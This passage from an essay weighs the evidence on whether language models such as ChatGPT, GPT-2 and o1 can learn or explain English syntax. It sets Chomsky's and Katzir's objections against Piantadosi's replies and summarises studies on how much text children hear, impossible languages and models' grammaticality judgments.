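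Piantadosi accepts that nobody yet knows how the models do it, but replies that some things in nature, perhaps including language, may have no explanation simple enough for people to understand. He may be right, but then it is hard to see how anyone could tell a good theory of human language from a good imitation of its output.

### The same answer from a different kind of learner

The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Piantadosi answers in a postscript, argues that good output does not make a model a theory of human cognition. If models resembled people, he says, they would draw the same conclusions as people from the same amount of language. Katzir considers this a weak requirement, because a model could meet it and still work nothing like a person, but he says current models fail it.

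Katzir's example is fairly close to Chomsky's, since it also depends on a missing noun phrase after a preposition. English allows "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about", which has a gap in each half, but not "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about his new idea", where the second half has no gap. Katzir gave ChatGPT longer versions of both, and it preferred the ungrammatical one. He and his colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in four other models. He thinks children hear too few sentences of this type to learn the rule without some innate bias.

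A later model that got this right would not change Katzir's mind, because it would have trained on far more words than any child hears. By the same reasoning, we learn little about people from a model's correct reading of the John sentence unless we know how much text the model trained on. This is a strong reply to the claim that models are theories of human language. It does not address the claim that the reading can be learned from text, and Katzir grants that a learner with suitable biases could learn linguists' rules from enough text.

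Katzir also argued that people and models make mistakes for different reasons. A person who gets lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" can go back and work it out. When he told GPT-3.5 to think longer, it again answered that the sentence made no sense. His argument is weaker for OpenAI's later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and do better on such sentences.

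Piantadosi answers that a few sentences a language model gets wrong can't decide between theories until the rival theory is also a working program that someone can test on the same sentences. Generative linguists seldom build such programs, so his objection is fair, but it doesn't address Katzir's point about learning from equal amounts of language.

### How much text a child hears

According to Kodner and colleagues, children hear at most about 10 million words a year, while GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, trained on 300 billion words and word pieces. A six-year-old has therefore heard at most about 60 million words, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 5,000 times as much.

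If sentences built like the John example occurred once in every million words (an invented rate), a six-year-old would have heard about 60 of them, and GPT-3 would have been trained on about 300,000. A learner might easily extract a pattern from 300,000 examples and miss it in 60, so GPT-3's success would not show whether a child could learn the pattern without innate help.

Piantadosi accepts that the gap is a factor of at least a few thousand. He thinks most of the extra text teaches models about meaning and the world, and he cites research finding that models trained on 10 to 100 million words pick up most features of syntax. A ten-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Kodner and colleagues distrust the tests behind that finding, which included BLiMP. They found that the verb is right next to its subject in two-thirds of BLiMP's items on subject-verb agreement. In the rest, the verb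 always agrees with the first noun, so a program could get full marks by always matching the verb to the leftmost noun.

The John sentence allows a similar shortcut. The rule "if the sentence ends in 'to', its subject is the addressee" works for that sentence and for "Mary is easy to talk to", but it wrongly makes John the addressee in "John needs someone to talk to".

Kodner and colleagues also argue from the mathematical theory of learning that no method can learn every computable language from a realistic amount of data in a realistic time. They conclude that a learner that succeeds with little data must consider only some of the possible grammars, and they ask what that restriction could be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". Piantadosi replies that every learner has biases, and that the question is whether these are specific to language and take the form Chomsky described. His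 argument is more convincing, because a general preference for simple patterns would also restrict a learner, and it would be odd to call that preference a grammar.

### Chomsky's answer to his critics

Chomsky responded to Piantadosi and others in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, an email interview with the sociologist Ramin Mirfakhraie published on 24 April 2023. He said that he had seen nothing from language models that posed "even a remote challenge" to his work, and that two flaws kept them from explaining how children learn language. The minor flaw was that they scan "astronomical amounts of data", while studies show that children have very little to go on. The major one was that they "do just as well with impossible languages that humans cannot acquire" as with the languages children learn. He compared them to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that can't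 happen, without distinguishing between them.

Mirfakhraie's introduction quotes the op-ed's lead-in to the John example, the statement that the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", but neither he nor Chomsky mentions the example. Roberts comes up only as a co-author of the op-ed and as a researcher whose work on language acquisition Chomsky praises.

In March, Chomsky and his co-authors had offered a likely misreading as a sign of what was wrong with the programs. The two objections he raised in April do not depend on ChatGPT misreading any sentence, so its answers about John, right or wrong, do not affect them. Piantadosi found this change of direction ironic. He wrote that linguists had argued for innate grammar on the grounds that learning from data was impossible, and now complained that such learning worked too well.

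Researchers have since tested the op-ed's premise about impossible languages, on which its prediction was partly based. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled or reversed words and others with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. In 2025 Katzir and three colleagues made similar comparisons in a wider range of languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the natural and impossible versions equally well. The premise is still disputed even for one small, old model, which makes it a poor basis for predicting how ChatGPT would read an English sentence.

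### Whether a program can explain syntax

In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested the op-ed's other claim more directly by asking language models to do a linguist's work. The 2025 version of the paper compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1 with Meta's Llama 3.1. The models had to draw the structure of sentences, usually by writing code for a tree diagram, and work out the sound rules of invented languages. There were 30 problems of each type. A score of 1 means every answer was correct.

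| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the structures of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or lower |
| Draw a sentence with one phrase inside another of the same type | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Show where a moved phrase came from | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

The third task is closest to the John sentence because the models had to mark a moved phrase's original position with a trace, as Chomsky does after the final "to". The 30 sentences included the "easy to please" type and questions that end in a preposition. Beguš and colleagues give no separate scores for these types, but the overall score of 0.93 means only about two of the 30 failed. They graded one movement per sentence, so a tree with a mistake elsewhere could still pass. For "When do you think she will arrive?", o1 correctly traced "when"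 to the end of the sentence, while GPT-4 added a stray "think she" there.

The invented languages are better evidence than the trees because o1 could not have looked up the answers. Each language consisted of 40 made-up words. In one, o1 worked out that consonants such as "f" and "s" become long between vowels.

Another of o1's answers involves a change of roles similar to the one in the John sentence. Beguš and colleagues asked it to add a layer of embedding to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". It changed the middle to "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote", which makes the philosopher the writer and Nietzsche the admirer. The result is very awkward but grammatical, and few people could produce it without writing it down.

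If explaining syntax means stating a rule and applying it to new material, the op-ed was roughly right about the programs of March 2023 but wrong about what such programs could later do. A correct syntax tree from o1 does not show that the model uses a similar structure when it processes a sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that asking a model about grammar is an indirect way to find out what it has learned. But the op-ed's complaint was that programs could not explain the rules, and the programs' explanations are the relevant evidence for judging that.

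### Failures on other sentences

ChatGPT's critics had better evidence available in early 2023 than the John sentence. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two slightly older OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight features of English, and half were ungrammatical. Each model was asked about each sentence ten times, and 57 per cent of the 2,400 answers were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

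The models answered "yes" about 75 per cent of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also changed when the same question was repeated. Eighty English speakers were much better at identifying the ungrammatical sentences on the same task, and they improved with repetition, while the models as a group did not.

Dentella and colleagues did not include the John construction among the eight features they tested. They also asked a different kind of question, whether sentences were grammatical, and a program that calls almost everything grammatical might still correctly identify who would be talking to John. Their results give good reason to doubt that ChatGPT's judgments of English matched people's in February 2023, but they neither support nor undermine the op-ed's prediction.

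In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, found problems in a newer program, o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. They gave it 26 prompts and later ran each one three more times, with similar results. The model accepted "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can also mean "follow". But it also accepted a version that replaced "dog" with the invented word "glart" and had one "glarts" too many. When asked for a sentence that breaks a grammatical rule, it offered "Who did who see?", which is grammatical.

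They also gave it 16 sentences to judge. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but also rejected three of the five that they counted as grammatical. In another test, it correctly placed only one of ten sentences that linguists rate as partly acceptable. Some of its reasons explained nothing. For example, it said that "Not three students arrived" was bad because it was "odd and ungrammatical". Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model could not reliably separate structure from meaning, and they reject Beguš and colleagues' more favourable view of such models.

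Some of Murphy and colleagues' official answers are doubtful. They count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul could be a pet offered as a prize, but many English speakers would probably reject the sentence, as the model did. The model also rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself" because John is too far from "himself", and they marked this wrong. Yet Kodner and colleagues describe the standard rule as requiring such a word to refer to the closest eligible noun, which here would be Mary. Linguists have long treated phrases like "picture of himself" as a special case, so the model gave the textbook rule and missed the exception. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they had no human scores for comparison, and that the model's bad tree diagrams may reflect trouble with drawing.

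These results do not support the op-ed's claim about John. A model can misjudge "himself" and still understand who would talk to whom, just as people who are baffled by the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog have no trouble with the one about John. The results do show that success on one construction is a poor guide to success on others. They also give Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull some support on explanation, since o3-mini-high sometimes gave the right verdict without a usable reason. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and Murphy and colleagues' findings may not hold for its successors.

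### Futrell and Mahowald's position between the two sides

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the op-ed's dismissal of the models and Piantadosi's dismissal of generative linguistics. Their article appeared online in July 2025 and in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026, with commentaries and a response. They say that language models are not a complete theory of language, and that nobody has one. They cite the op-ed for the views that models are too unlike people to be relevant, and that we learn nothing when a system that can learn almost any pattern learns English. They call such views short-sighted, because the models have learned structures that many linguists said such models could not learn.

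Chomsky had made a similar forecast in 2015, when he and four colleagues contrasted "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" with the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" According to Futrell and Mahowald, the five claimed that statistical methods could not tell such sentences apart without built-in structure. Neural networks have since done well on several tests of sentences with gaps, though Katzir's example shows that they did not master all such sentences.

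Futrell and Mahowald also answer the complaint that models learn only what is likely. They agree that a sentence's probability is a bad measure of whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Comparing minimal pairs avoids this problem. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is the nearer noun, and GPT-2 usually does.

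This kind of evidence shows less about the John sentence than about grammatical agreement. Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model may master the form of a construction without being able to work out what it implies.
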